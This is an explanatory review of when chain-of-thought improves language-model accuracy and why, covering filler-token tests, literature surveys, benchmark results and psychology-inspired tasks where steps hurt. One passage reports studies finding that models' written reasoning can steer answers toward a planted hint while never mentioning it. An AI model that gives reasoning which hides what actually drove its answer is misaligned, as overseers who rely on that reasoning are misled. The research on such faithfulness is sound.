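# Which tasks gain from chain-of-thought, and what the pattern shows about how it works

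## What chain-of-thought is and four accounts of why it might help

Chain-of-thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Suppose a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model may answer immediately, or it may first write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and then answer 9. Since about 2021, researchers have found that models often do better when they write the steps first. The improvement is large in mathematics, symbol manipulation and following long procedures, and small in many other tasks. Researchers still disagree about what the steps contribute.

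### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. To choose the next token, the model does a forward pass, which means running the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position in the text, and the top layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.

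The model then adds the chosen token to the text, and the next pass takes it as input. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes chain-of-thought as a way of moving the results of hidden computation into a token sequence that later passes can use. It adds that later computation may ignore these results.

To multiply 38 × 47, a model that answers directly has to reach 1,786 more or less in one pass. The number may take two tokens, but the first already commits the model to the leading digits. A model that writes steps can first write 38 × 7 = 266 and then 38 × 40 = 1,520, which are both much easier to compute. Both results are then in the text, so the pass that begins the answer only has to read them and add.

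The example illustrates the mechanism but does not mark the limit of what a model can do without written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication, and its direct answers began to falter only when both numbers had three digits. With written steps, the same model stayed close to perfect. Large models can do far more without written steps. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solves about half of the competition problems that would take a human contestant 3.5 minutes without writing anything first, though the human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates. The formal limits of a single pass concern problems that grow without bound, so one multiplication problem can't establish them.

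Later passes can also look up hidden states from earlier positions through attention. This doesn't give the model more layers to work with, because what layer 20 computed at an earlier position is available only to layer 21 and above. A written token goes back in at the bottom and can pass through the whole stack again, but it carries less information than the hidden state that produced it. *Write Back the $\Delta$* (2026) describes what survives from one step to the next as a low-bandwidth projection of a richer computation, at a rate of one token per step. For example, once the model has written the answer to 38 × 7, the text contains only the three digits, not whatever else the hidden state held about the calculation.

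### Direct answering, prompting and gain

In direct answering, the model writes nothing before its final answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, got direct answers by instructing models, for example, to generate the answer immediately. They also checked where the answer appeared in the output, because current models tend to write out steps without being asked.

A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and a question but no solved examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to produce chain-of-thought. A few-shot prompt includes several solved examples, and the model imitates their form, so examples that show steps lead it to write steps in its answers. A prompted model is a general model that writes steps because the prompt asks for them.

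A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Some are hybrids, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used hybrids in *Thinking to Recall* because the same weights, and so the same stored knowledge, are used in both modes. They also warn that a model may do better with reasoning on because it had more training in that mode.

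Gain is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points, for the same model and task. PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, correctly solved 17.9% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark with direct answering and 56.9% with chain-of-thought, a gain of 39.0 points. On ASDiv, an easier set, its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.9%, a gain of 1.8 points. Sprague and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so a strictly fair comparison would use the same amount for both, for instance by pooling the answers to several direct prompts.

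### Scratchpads and the first prompts

Having a transformer write down its working goes back to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). They found that models able to write short programs could not predict what those programs would output. They attributed this to making the model do the whole computation in one forward pass. They kept the architecture but changed the task, so that the model learned to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before giving its answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives 8, and that the sum is 86.

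Models trained on sums of up to eight digits were tested on sums of nine and ten digits. Those without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one improved steadily as model size increased. On small synthetic Python programs, a fine-tuned model with 137 billion parameters predicted the output correctly 20% of the time when it answered directly and 41.5% of the time when it traced the program line by line. But on programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, tracing scored 5% and direct prediction 10%.

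Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced training with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, written in ordinary language. They used eight examples for most of the arithmetic sets and extended the method from arithmetic to commonsense questions. In an appendix, they guessed that the gain would be largest when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is flat, meaning that direct answers hardly improve as models grow. GSM8K met all three conditions. On word problems with only one or two steps, PaLM already scored 90% or more when answering directly, and the gain was small.

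This was a good guess from a single set of experiments, but its conditions have not held up equally well. The condition on size reflects the models of 2022, in which prompting brought gains only at around 100 billion parameters; the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues trained on multiplication relied heavily on its written steps. The condition about several steps doesn't specify what kind of step matters, since a carry in addition and an objection in an argument are both steps. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "reasoning" at all.

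### Four accounts

According to the storage account, written steps help because they keep intermediate results, and an up-to-date record of a changing situation, where later steps can use them. Nye and colleagues gave this as one advantage of the scratchpad, and Zhu and colleagues compare the written values to variables in a computer program. Examples include the partial products of 38 × 47 and, in a puzzle where several people in turn flip a coin or leave it alone, the running record of which side is up.

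On the deliberation account, the steps help because the model weighs considerations, compares options and revises its view. For example, if asked whether a contract covers an unusual event, the model would weigh the contract's wording against its evident purpose and might change its initial view. This is a working definition of deliberation, and philosophers generally require more.

Chain-of-thought may also help a model recall facts. A model may have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Writing down related facts may help the model recall it, much as naming a singer's other albums can help a person remember the one they forgot. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar view of questions about a single fact, on the grounds that the model already stores the answer and has nothing to derive.

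According to the extra-computation account, chain-of-thought helps because each token between question and answer gives the model another run through its layers, which it can use for hidden work regardless of what the token is. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this is possible in principle. They gave small transformers a list of number tuples and asked whether any three summed to zero, counting each digit modulo 10. The models could learn to solve this with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. Each dot can compute the sum of one pair in parallel, and a later layer can look for a third tuple that completes the triple. This method fails when one step needs the result of an earlier one, and the models learned it only from training data designed to teach a parallel solution.

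Experimenters usually test the extra-computation account by putting filler text, such as those dots, in place of the reasoning and measuring how accuracy changes. They can also alter one written value, say 266 to 276, and let the model continue. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | Tasks that should gain | Filler in place of the steps | One written value changed |
|---|---|---|---|
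| Storage | Those in which later steps need earlier results, or a situation changes step by step | Most of the gain goes | Later steps and the answer change to match (1,796 for 1,786) |
| Deliberation | Those with competing considerations, including questions of law, morals or common sense | The gain goes | The answer moves if the value carries weight; the model may also spot the clash and correct it |
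| Recall | Those that turn on a stored fact that is hard to retrieve, even with no steps to carry out | The gain goes | Little effect, unless the value was itself a cue to the fact |
| Extra computation | Those too large for one pass whose parts can run side by side | The gain stays | No effect |

Tests with filler text, then, can count for or against extra computation, but they can't distinguish between storage, deliberation and recall, which all need the text to have content. The pattern of tasks that gain is more useful for that. Gains confined to tasks with intermediate results would favour storage, while large gains on questions with competing considerations and nothing to calculate would favour deliberation. Changing a value in the text also helps, but only some results are clear. If the answer follows the altered number, the model was reading it. If the answer stays the same, the text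 may have had no role, or the model may have worked out 38 × 7 again without using the written result.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested three alternatives to a full chain of thought. In the first, the model wrote only dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as when it answered directly, which they took as evidence against the extra computation account. In the second, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. This also brought no improvement, and they concluded that the steps do more than activate knowledge. But text written after an answer cannot help the model recall facts for that answer, so the experiment rules out a benefit from the style of the examples but not one from recall. In the third, the model wrote only an equation, which helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where part of the difficulty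 was turning the story into an equation.

The finding that dots do not improve answers has not held for newer models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) confirmed it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using eight multiple-choice tasks and a model of that time. But in the December 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics when filler came before its direct answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found intermediate values in the hidden states at the filler positions of two open-weight models that also benefit. So a gain that remains when filler replaces the written steps does not fully refute the storage account, since the model may be storing its results without writing them.

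The accounts can all be true at once. Writing "266" stores a value and also gives the model more computation. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes tokens as external memory and notes that each one adds a pass through the model's layers. Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for both recall and extra computation in the same model. Deliberation also seems to need storage, because a model that compares two options has to keep the first one somewhere while it writes about the second. Researchers disagree about whether storage is enough to explain the gains or whether something more like weighing options is also needed.

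The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies only branching methods, such as Tree-of-Thoughts prompting, as able to maintain alternative candidates, which excludes plain chain-of-thought and scratchpads. This distinction would favour the narrow answer, but it is probably too sharp for current reasoning models. Gekhman and colleagues read their models' reasoning and found that it often lists candidate answers. Listing candidates is still not the same as comparing them in a way that changes the outcome.

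### Gain and dependence on the text

A gain in accuracy does not prove that the written steps produced the answer, and the steps may have changed answers even when there is no gain. Suppose that on 100 questions the steps turn ten wrong answers right and nine right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by only one point, although 19 answers changed.

Lanham and colleagues measured separately how much chain-of-thought raised accuracy and how much the answer depended on the chain. To measure dependence, they cut each chain short after every sentence, asked for an answer at that point and recorded how often it differed from the answer given after the full chain. This score is zero if cutting the chain never changes the answer. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service examination, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by about 1 point, and the score was 0.26, the second highest of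 the eight tasks. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but the score was only 0.05. MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, both scored 0.12, but chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 3.8 points on MMLU and lowered it by 4.7 on HellaSwag.

Whether the text truly explains the answer is a separate question. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. In some small models trained on a stronger reasoning model's output, the steps led towards the hinted option and confidence in it rose along the way, but the steps never mentioned the hint. The text guided the answer but left out a reason for it. In the full reasoning models, they also found the reverse, where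 the steps acknowledged the hint but the model's confidence in the hinted answer started high and barely changed.

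## Surveys of published results and direct tests on prompted models

To test whether chain-of-thought helps on the tasks where the storage account predicts it will, researchers have collected comparisons from earlier papers and run many models on many datasets with and without intermediate steps. Nearly all of this work concerns prompted models from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones have since replaced them all, so the numbers below apply to prompting in that generation.

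### Two surveys of the literature

Sprague and colleagues searched the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. They read those and kept the 110 that compared it with direct answering, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Each comparison had to use the same model and dataset. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they took the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They left out methods that sample many chains or call outside tools. They sorted the datasets into 14 categories by task description, without regard to the scores.

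Symbolic and algorithmic tasks gained 14.2 points on average, mathematics 12.3 and logic 6.9. The symbolic category includes sorting words, finding the shortest path through a graph, and tracking an object such as a coin through a series of changes. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9% across these three categories combined, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across all the others.

A few tasks outside the three categories also gained a lot, and Sprague and colleagues examined the ten largest of these outliers. Several require calculating or combining something. In one navigation task from BIG-Bench Hard, the model has to count steps taken in different directions. In the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, each question asks for a verdict on two separate situations, so the model has to retain the first verdict while it works out the second. The storage account explains both gains. The gain on a legal task, in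 which the model judges arguments about civil procedure, is harder to explain this way. Sprague and colleagues note that this task requires substantial reasoning, but such arguments have no accepted formal system behind them, and the deliberation account would predict a gain there. Two more outliers, one on how far a speaker is committed to a claim and one on getting models to state their confidence, fit no obvious pattern.

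This way of handling outliers is also a little too convenient, because the survey looked harder for hidden symbolic steps in the tasks that gained than in those that didn't, where a determined reader could probably find some too. The average gain of 0.7 points for the other categories is a sounder result because it doesn't depend on this reinterpretation.

A second survey covers more papers with less human labour. In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to find and extract results from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2023 and 2024. They collected 18,127 results for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 1,737 papers. They then selected cases where one table reported results for the same model with and without chain-of-thought under otherwise the same conditions. A person decided which prompts counted as chain-of-thought,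 and GPT-4o assigned the tasks to the earlier survey's categories.

Mathematics gained 14.61 points from chain-of-thought and symbolic tasks gained 8.85, while logic gained only 2.39. Resampling the results many times showed how reliably each average gain stayed above zero. Because some of the many tests would succeed by luck, a Bonferroni correction divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.00227. Mathematics and symbolic tasks passed easily. Logic had a p-value of 0.0084, which meets the usual threshold but not the corrected one.

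Commonsense tasks gained 5.41 points, more than twice as much as logic, but also failed the significance test, with a p-value of 0.045. Questions that chain several facts together gained only 2.05 points but passed. A failed test here means that the results were too few or too scattered to rule out chance, so the commonsense figure leaves open an effect that the first survey gives no reason to expect. When Park and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers, only mathematics and symbolic tasks stayed significant. Commonsense tasks gained 5.61 points, but the results were still too scattered to rule out chance.

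Across all tasks, the median gain was only 1.3 points for prompts without solved examples and 0.9 points for prompts with them, and more than a quarter of the comparisons showed a loss. The two surveys cover research from roughly the same two years, and many conference papers also appear on arXiv, so their agreement on mathematics comes partly from counting some of the same experiments twice.

### The disagreement over logic

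The surveys differ most on logic, where the gain is 6.9 points in one and 2.39 in the other. The difference matters because logic is a good test of the storage account. A long deduction has intermediate results, just as a long sum does. If deduction gained nothing from chain-of-thought, the benefit might be limited to arithmetic.

Mistakes in automatic extraction are one possible cause. Park and colleagues checked 40 records and found that GPT-4o had identified the prompting method correctly 86.3% of the time. Confusing the two kinds of prompt would shrink the measured gain in both logic and mathematics, yet their figure for mathematics is higher than the manual survey's. Errors in sorting tasks into categories could affect logic alone, but nobody has measured them.

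The choice of models probably matters more. Over two thirds of the automatically extracted results come from GPT-4, while the manual survey covers whatever models the 110 papers used, including much weaker ones. A strong model may solve a short syllogism directly, so chain-of-thought would add little accuracy. For GPT-4, the automatic survey has 553 comparisons and the manual one has 168, so the automatic survey's lower figure is probably the better guide to that model.

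Sprague and colleagues' logic category also mixes deduction, induction and analogy, and only deduction has a standard formal system. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small open model Alpaca on puzzles that mostly require finding a rule behind a pattern rather than deduction. Scores with chain-of-thought were no higher overall, and they fell for every model on a multiple-choice version of one pattern-completion test. A survey would therefore report a small gain for logic if it included many puzzles of this kind, but could report a large one if it included many deductions.

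Even within deduction, the gain varies a great deal. ContextHub is a set of logic problems stated in everyday language, some deductive (what follows from these facts?) and some abductive (what would explain this outcome?). When the prompt contained solved examples, chain-of-thought raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 42.5% to 90.2% on the harder deductive problems and from 47.8% to 48.6% on the matching abductive ones. Without solved examples, the same model gained 5.5 points on deduction and 20.9 on abduction. These results give mixed support to the storage explanation, under which deduction should gain more because each conclusion feeds the next. An average over "logic" therefore depends heavily on which problems and prompts it includes, and we can't tell from either survey's figure how much a long deduction gains from written steps.

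### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

A survey depends on what other people chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets, with the same prompts and scoring throughout. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available in mid-2024.

They call a task symbolic if it can be put into a natural and generally accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. "What is 12 × 4?" is symbolic, but asking where on a river one could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, even though someone could build a physical simulation of it. They use "soft reasoning" for tasks in ordinary language that go beyond simple inference, such as the reading passages in the American law school admission test (LSAT). The table gives their averages for prompts without solved examples. The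 last column, calculated from those averages, shows the share of direct-answering errors that chain-of-thought eliminates.

| Category | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | 36% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 5% |
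| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | 4% |

The largest gain was on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, where chain-of-thought raised average accuracy from 32% to 84%. On GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers, accuracy rose from 13% to 43%. The larger numbers lowered accuracy both with and without chain-of-thought, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in carrying out the arithmetic.

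The average gain for mathematics is too low because it includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with or without chain-of-thought, which is what guessing would produce. Even the strongest models scored this low, so a fault in the test seems more likely than a real lack of gain. Without GPQA, the gain in mathematics is about 37 points.

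Sprague and colleagues tested whether the small gains in the three lower categories could be due to chance. They compared the two conditions question by question for each of 14 models on each of 13 datasets, again with a strict correction for the number of tests. Of the 182 comparisons, 59 (about a third) showed a significant improvement. Twenty-six of the 59 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, both of which contain mathematics. Ten models improved on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, and the remaining improvements were scattered across other datasets. The data therefore show some gains outside mathematics and logic, but these are usually small and concentrated in a few datasets.

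### Gains as a share of the remaining errors

A model that answers 75% of commonsense questions correctly without chain-of-thought can gain at most 25 points from it, while a model that answers 23% of mathematics questions correctly can gain 77. Comparing gains in points could therefore make chain-of-thought look specialised for mathematics merely because direct answering left more room for improvement there. The share of errors removed adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the error rate under direct answering. For mathematics, it is 27.6 divided by 77.4, or 36%.

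The adjustment leaves the order of the categories unchanged, but it brings knowledge questions close to symbolic tasks, with 16% of errors removed against 20%. In points, the symbolic gain was more than twice as large. The adjustment hardly changes the result for soft reasoning. Direct answering left 41.7 points of room there, not much less than the 54.8 points in the symbolic category, so a ceiling cannot explain why chain-of-thought removed only a twentieth of the errors.

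The knowledge category averages four datasets, and more than half of its gain comes from MMLU Pro, where accuracy rose from 43% to 54%. Gains there were largest in mathematics, physics, chemistry and business, and the business questions often involve sums of money.

Part of the remaining gain comes from formatting. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, GPT-4o mini rose from 82.6% to 93.3% with chain-of-thought. But the scoring program had failed to find an answer in 10% of its direct responses and in none of its responses with steps. If those failures counted as wrong answers, as the scores suggest, they account for nearly all of the improvement. The same pattern appears with Qwen 2 7B. Without these two models, the average gain on the dataset falls from 2.5 points to 1.3. Formatting can also lower chain-of-thought scores. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical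 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 5.2 points when it wrote steps, and the program could not find an answer in 4.6% of those responses.

Strong models gained more than the average on soft reasoning. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o from 65.9% to 74.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.6% to 75.7%, a gain of 8.1 points each, compared with an average of 2.0 over all models. It removed 24% of GPT-4o's errors and 25% of Claude's, close to the 28% and 30% it removed on symbolic tasks. Measured by share of errors removed, most of the contrast between symbolic tasks and soft reasoning therefore disappears in these two models, which came closest to later ones. Commonsense questions still gained almost nothing, 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.5 for Claude.

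This finding deserves more attention, but it doesn't show that strong models benefit from weighing considerations. For both models, most of the gain in soft reasoning comes from one dataset, MuSR. GPT-4o's gains on the three law school sections are also suspect, because between 2.5% and 9.7% of its direct answers in each section were unreadable, enough to account for most or all of the improvement.

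### StrategyQA, MuSR and free responses

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them. Answering whether Aristotle used a laptop requires knowing roughly when he lived and when laptops appeared, and comparing the two. With chain-of-thought, average accuracy rose from 69% to 73%. Sprague and colleagues point out that the dataset's makers designed it to reward breaking a question into parts. They add that each part is easy to carry out, which would explain the modest gain. GPT-4o did not gain, going from 85.5% to 84.5%. The storage account can explain the gain in the weaker models, since the two dates are intermediate results. But the recall account explains it equally well, because writing "Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC" also retrieves the fact.

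MuSR consists of long stories with questions about them. In the murder mysteries, the culprit is the suspect who had a motive, the means and an opportunity. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these from 70.8% to 87.6%. In the object placement stories, characters move things around, sometimes unseen by others, and the question asks where a given character would look for an object. Accuracy on these rose from 45.3% to 67.6%. Both tasks involve record-keeping, since the model has to compare three findings for each suspect in the mysteries and track what each character has seen in the placement stories. But deciding whether a quarrel over an inheritance amounts to a motive takes judgement. Sprague and colleagues call the dataset semi-symbolic because it combines the two. The gains fit the storage account well but don't rule out deliberation.

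The third part of MuSR asks the model to assign people to jobs according to their skills and how well they get along. Without solved examples, chain-of-thought lowered average accuracy slightly, from 56% to 53%. With one solved example in the prompt, it raised accuracy by 25.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sprague and colleagues attribute the change to the final step, which the example makes much clearer than the instructions do. It seems that these models could carry out a procedure for the task once they had seen one, but did not find one when only told to think step by step. That favours the narrow account, although the comparison covers a single task and smaller models benefited much less.

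Chain-of-thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, although the storage account would predict one because the questions have an explicit chain of steps, with the answer to one part needed for the next. One possible reason is that the prompt contains the relevant passages and each step only requires finding a name in them, so a model may be able to do two or three steps in a single pass. So having intermediate results is not enough to produce a gain if the model can easily get them without writing them down.

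Most of the datasets are multiple-choice, and listed options might make direct answering unusually easy. MuSiQue also helps with this worry because it asks for a short answer in the model's own words, which Sprague and colleagues had GPT-4o check against the correct one. They also tested BiGGen Bench, which asks for full written responses. They told the model to plan its response first, then removed the plan and had GPT-4o mini grade the response from 1 to 5. The share of responses graded 4 or better rose by less than one percentage point on average, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12.1 points and Qwen 2 7B lost 23.7.

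Neither dataset suggests that chain-of-thought has a large benefit that multiple-choice questions fail to measure. The BiGGen Bench result is hard to interpret, though, because a model that answers directly may still reason within a long written response. Some of the questions were about mathematics, where written steps clearly help in other formats, but even there planning beforehand helped little.

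### The equals sign

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to moral philosophy, so an average gain doesn't show which subjects improved. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would predict which questions benefit from chain-of-thought. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and the model's written steps, and found that the equals sign alone predicted the benefit as well as the whole classifier did. They then divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the written steps.

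"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports that questions with an equals sign account for up to 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU, but the share varies widely between models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B, with a median of about 62% over the 14 models. Llama 3.1 70B's total gain was also very small, at 1.9 points, of which 1.8 came from these questions. The share was higher on MMLU Pro, with a median of about 89%.

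Questions with equals signs made up only about a tenth of MMLU, but they contributed 2.4 of the 4.2 points GPT-4o gained from chain-of-thought. Adjusted for their share of the test, that is a gain of about 23 points on these questions, compared with 2 points on the others.

The model writes out steps only in the chain-of-thought condition, so an equals sign in the output is partly a result of chain-of-thought. Sorting questions by it can therefore create a pattern that the questions themselves don't have. Suppose 100 questions are all alike, and on each the model has an even chance of finding a useful calculation. On 50 it finds one, writes an equation and answers correctly. On the other 50 it writes prose and does no better than without chain-of-thought. Sorting by output then puts the entire gain in the first group, and half of the questions seem unable to benefit, although all of them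 had the same chance.

Sorting by equals sign can also miss symbolic work. A model may write that twice twelve is twenty-four, or work through a logical rule in words, and both would be counted in the group without an equals sign. This error works in the opposite direction, and the published totals are not enough to tell which error is larger. Almost all of Llama 2 7B's gain came from the group without an equals sign, which shows that the sorting depends on the model as well as on the questions.

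The subject of a question is fixed before the model writes anything, so sorting by subject avoids the problem. With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 88.4% in elementary mathematics and from 39.6% to 71.5% in high-school mathematics, the two subjects with the largest share of errors removed. But the subject called "miscellaneous" ranked third, rising from 83.9% to 89.9% over 783 questions, or about 47 more correct answers. For the 70B version, medical genetics ranked second, but that is weak evidence because the subject has only 100 questions and the gain was four correct answers.

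The differences in gain between subjects support the central claim that calculation accounts for much of the gain, and this evidence doesn't depend on the model's output. When a model gained on a question, it had often written an equation, identified by its equals sign, as we would expect if the storage account is right. But the equals sign can't be used to predict which questions would benefit. Sprague and colleagues found no feature that could predict this for questions without mathematics.

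### Computation, categories and prompts

Giving chain-of-thought and direct answering the same amount of computation would probably shrink the gains. It could eliminate an average gain of one or two points, but it is much less likely to eliminate a 52-point gain on GSM8K, because pooling several direct answers helps little when most of them are wrong.

The amount of text doesn't predict the gain. GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,153 characters before its answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1,086 on CommonsenseQA, but its accuracy rose by 38.1 points on MATH and fell by 0.8 on CommonsenseQA. It wrote the most, 2,698 characters, when assigning people to jobs in MuSR, and gained 0.4 points. This counts against a simple form of the extra-computation account, in which more tokens help with any task. But commonsense questions may not need the extra computation, so experiments that replace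 the text with filler are more informative.

The researchers also assigned tasks to categories by hand, and several choices are debatable. The logic games of the law school test count as soft reasoning, although their rules ("neither Olivia nor Robert can give an afternoon report") translate directly into formal logic. Counting them as symbolic would lower that category's average gain, since the 2024 models scored about 26% with direct answering and 28% with steps, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. A formal task may therefore show no gain because it is too easy to need steps or too hard to solve even with them. Its category is a useful guide to the gain only when its difficulty lies between these extremes.

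Four common chain-of-thought prompts gave similar results when tested with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. Memorisation could make the gain from chain-of-thought look smaller, since a model that has seen a question in training can answer it directly. Sprague and colleagues reply that they included small models, recent datasets, and datasets such as GSM8K-Hard, where direct answers are too often wrong to come from memory.

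*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, presented at a workshop in April 2026, shows how much the details of prompting and scoring can matter even within mathematics. Vats, Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o 28,000 school-level problems, 500 on each of 56 topics. Accuracy was 28.8% when the prompt demanded only the final answer and 39.0% when it asked for steps. With steps, accuracy was 33.1 points higher in algebra and 29.8 points higher in converting units and times, unchanged in calculus and probability, and 32.5 points lower on problems about comparing and ordering numbers.

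The paper's data make a scoring fault a more likely explanation for the losses than its suggestion that written steps disturb a holistic process needed for ordering numbers. Accuracy with steps was 0% on 13 topics, including true-or-false questions such as whether a number is prime, where guessing would get many right. In a follow-up experiment on one kind of sorting problem, the model scored 28% when it had to solve the problem internally and 76% when it could reason in writing. The algebra result agrees with the older tests, but the losses are not good evidence that steps harm mathematics. The paper also uses a model from 2024, so it cannot show whether the pattern has lasted in newer ones.

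In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke and colleagues (2025), at the Wharton School, claim that asking models for steps has become less useful over time. The value of asking for steps differs from the gain as defined here, because models that already write out steps unasked may gain nothing from the instruction, even where the steps themselves help.

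## Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

A gain near zero is consistent with the storage account, because writing down results shouldn't much change accuracy on a task that doesn't require storing them. A loss is harder to reconcile with that account. More than a quarter of the comparisons that Park and colleagues collected showed a loss, but many of those may be due to noise or unreadable answers. Studies designed to find losses provide better evidence.

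### Six tasks from psychology

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) started with findings from psychology that people do worse on some tasks when they think in words. They sorted these findings into six types, chose the most representative study of each type and enlarged it into a test for models. The first version's abstract gives two conditions for expecting written steps to lower accuracy: verbal thinking must hurt people at the task, and the constraints that explain this must also apply to language models. According to the abstract, three of the six tasks meet both conditions and the other three meet only the first.

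| Task | Size | GPT-4o, direct answering | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string follows an unstated grammar | 4,400 problems | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six of seven lost accuracy |
| Matching a face to one of five pictures | 500 problems | 64.0% | 51.2% | All five lost accuracy, one not significantly |
| Learning labels when the obvious rule has exceptions | 240 lists | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes | Both learned more slowly |
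| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | 3,216 problems | 53.2% (largest set) | 93.9% (largest set) | Mixed |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 100 problems | 38% | 40% | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | 300 choices | 80% (clearest choices) | 87% (clearest choices) | Two mostly gained, one often failed to answer |

In the grammar task, a small network of points and lettered arrows generates the strings, and any path through it spells a valid string. The prompt contained 15 valid strings, and the model had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings were valid and half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%. People can often recognise valid strings without being able to state the rules, and in some studies they do worse when they try to state them.

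The 36.3-point drop that Liu and colleagues highlight in their abstract comes from comparing two models. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them with direct answering. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they had no direct score for it. But GPT-4o scored only about 62.5% on 440 problems when it wrote steps, so most of the difference also appears within one model. The other models changed much less, from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of them had scored above 71% directly, so their scores had less room to fall.

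Liu and colleagues expected written steps to lower accuracy on faces because words are too coarse to separate people who look alike. In the main test, all five candidates in each problem matched the same description, down to eye colour and hair type. In a follow-up experiment, the candidates had different descriptions, so words should have helped. Written steps instead lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32% on 100 problems, a bigger drop than in the main test. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the finding generalises, but it also suggests that coarse language is not the main cause.

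In the third task, the model sorted ten vehicles into two classes. Each vehicle had a unique licence plate, one feature that matched its class about 80% of the time, and three irrelevant features. The model guessed each vehicle's class, received the correct answer, and went through the list up to 15 times with everything earlier still in the prompt. From the second pass on, it only had to look up the plate. With direct answering, GPT-4o had every label right by the second or third pass. With chain-of-thought, it did better on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up, but then stalled at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using the 80% feature alone.

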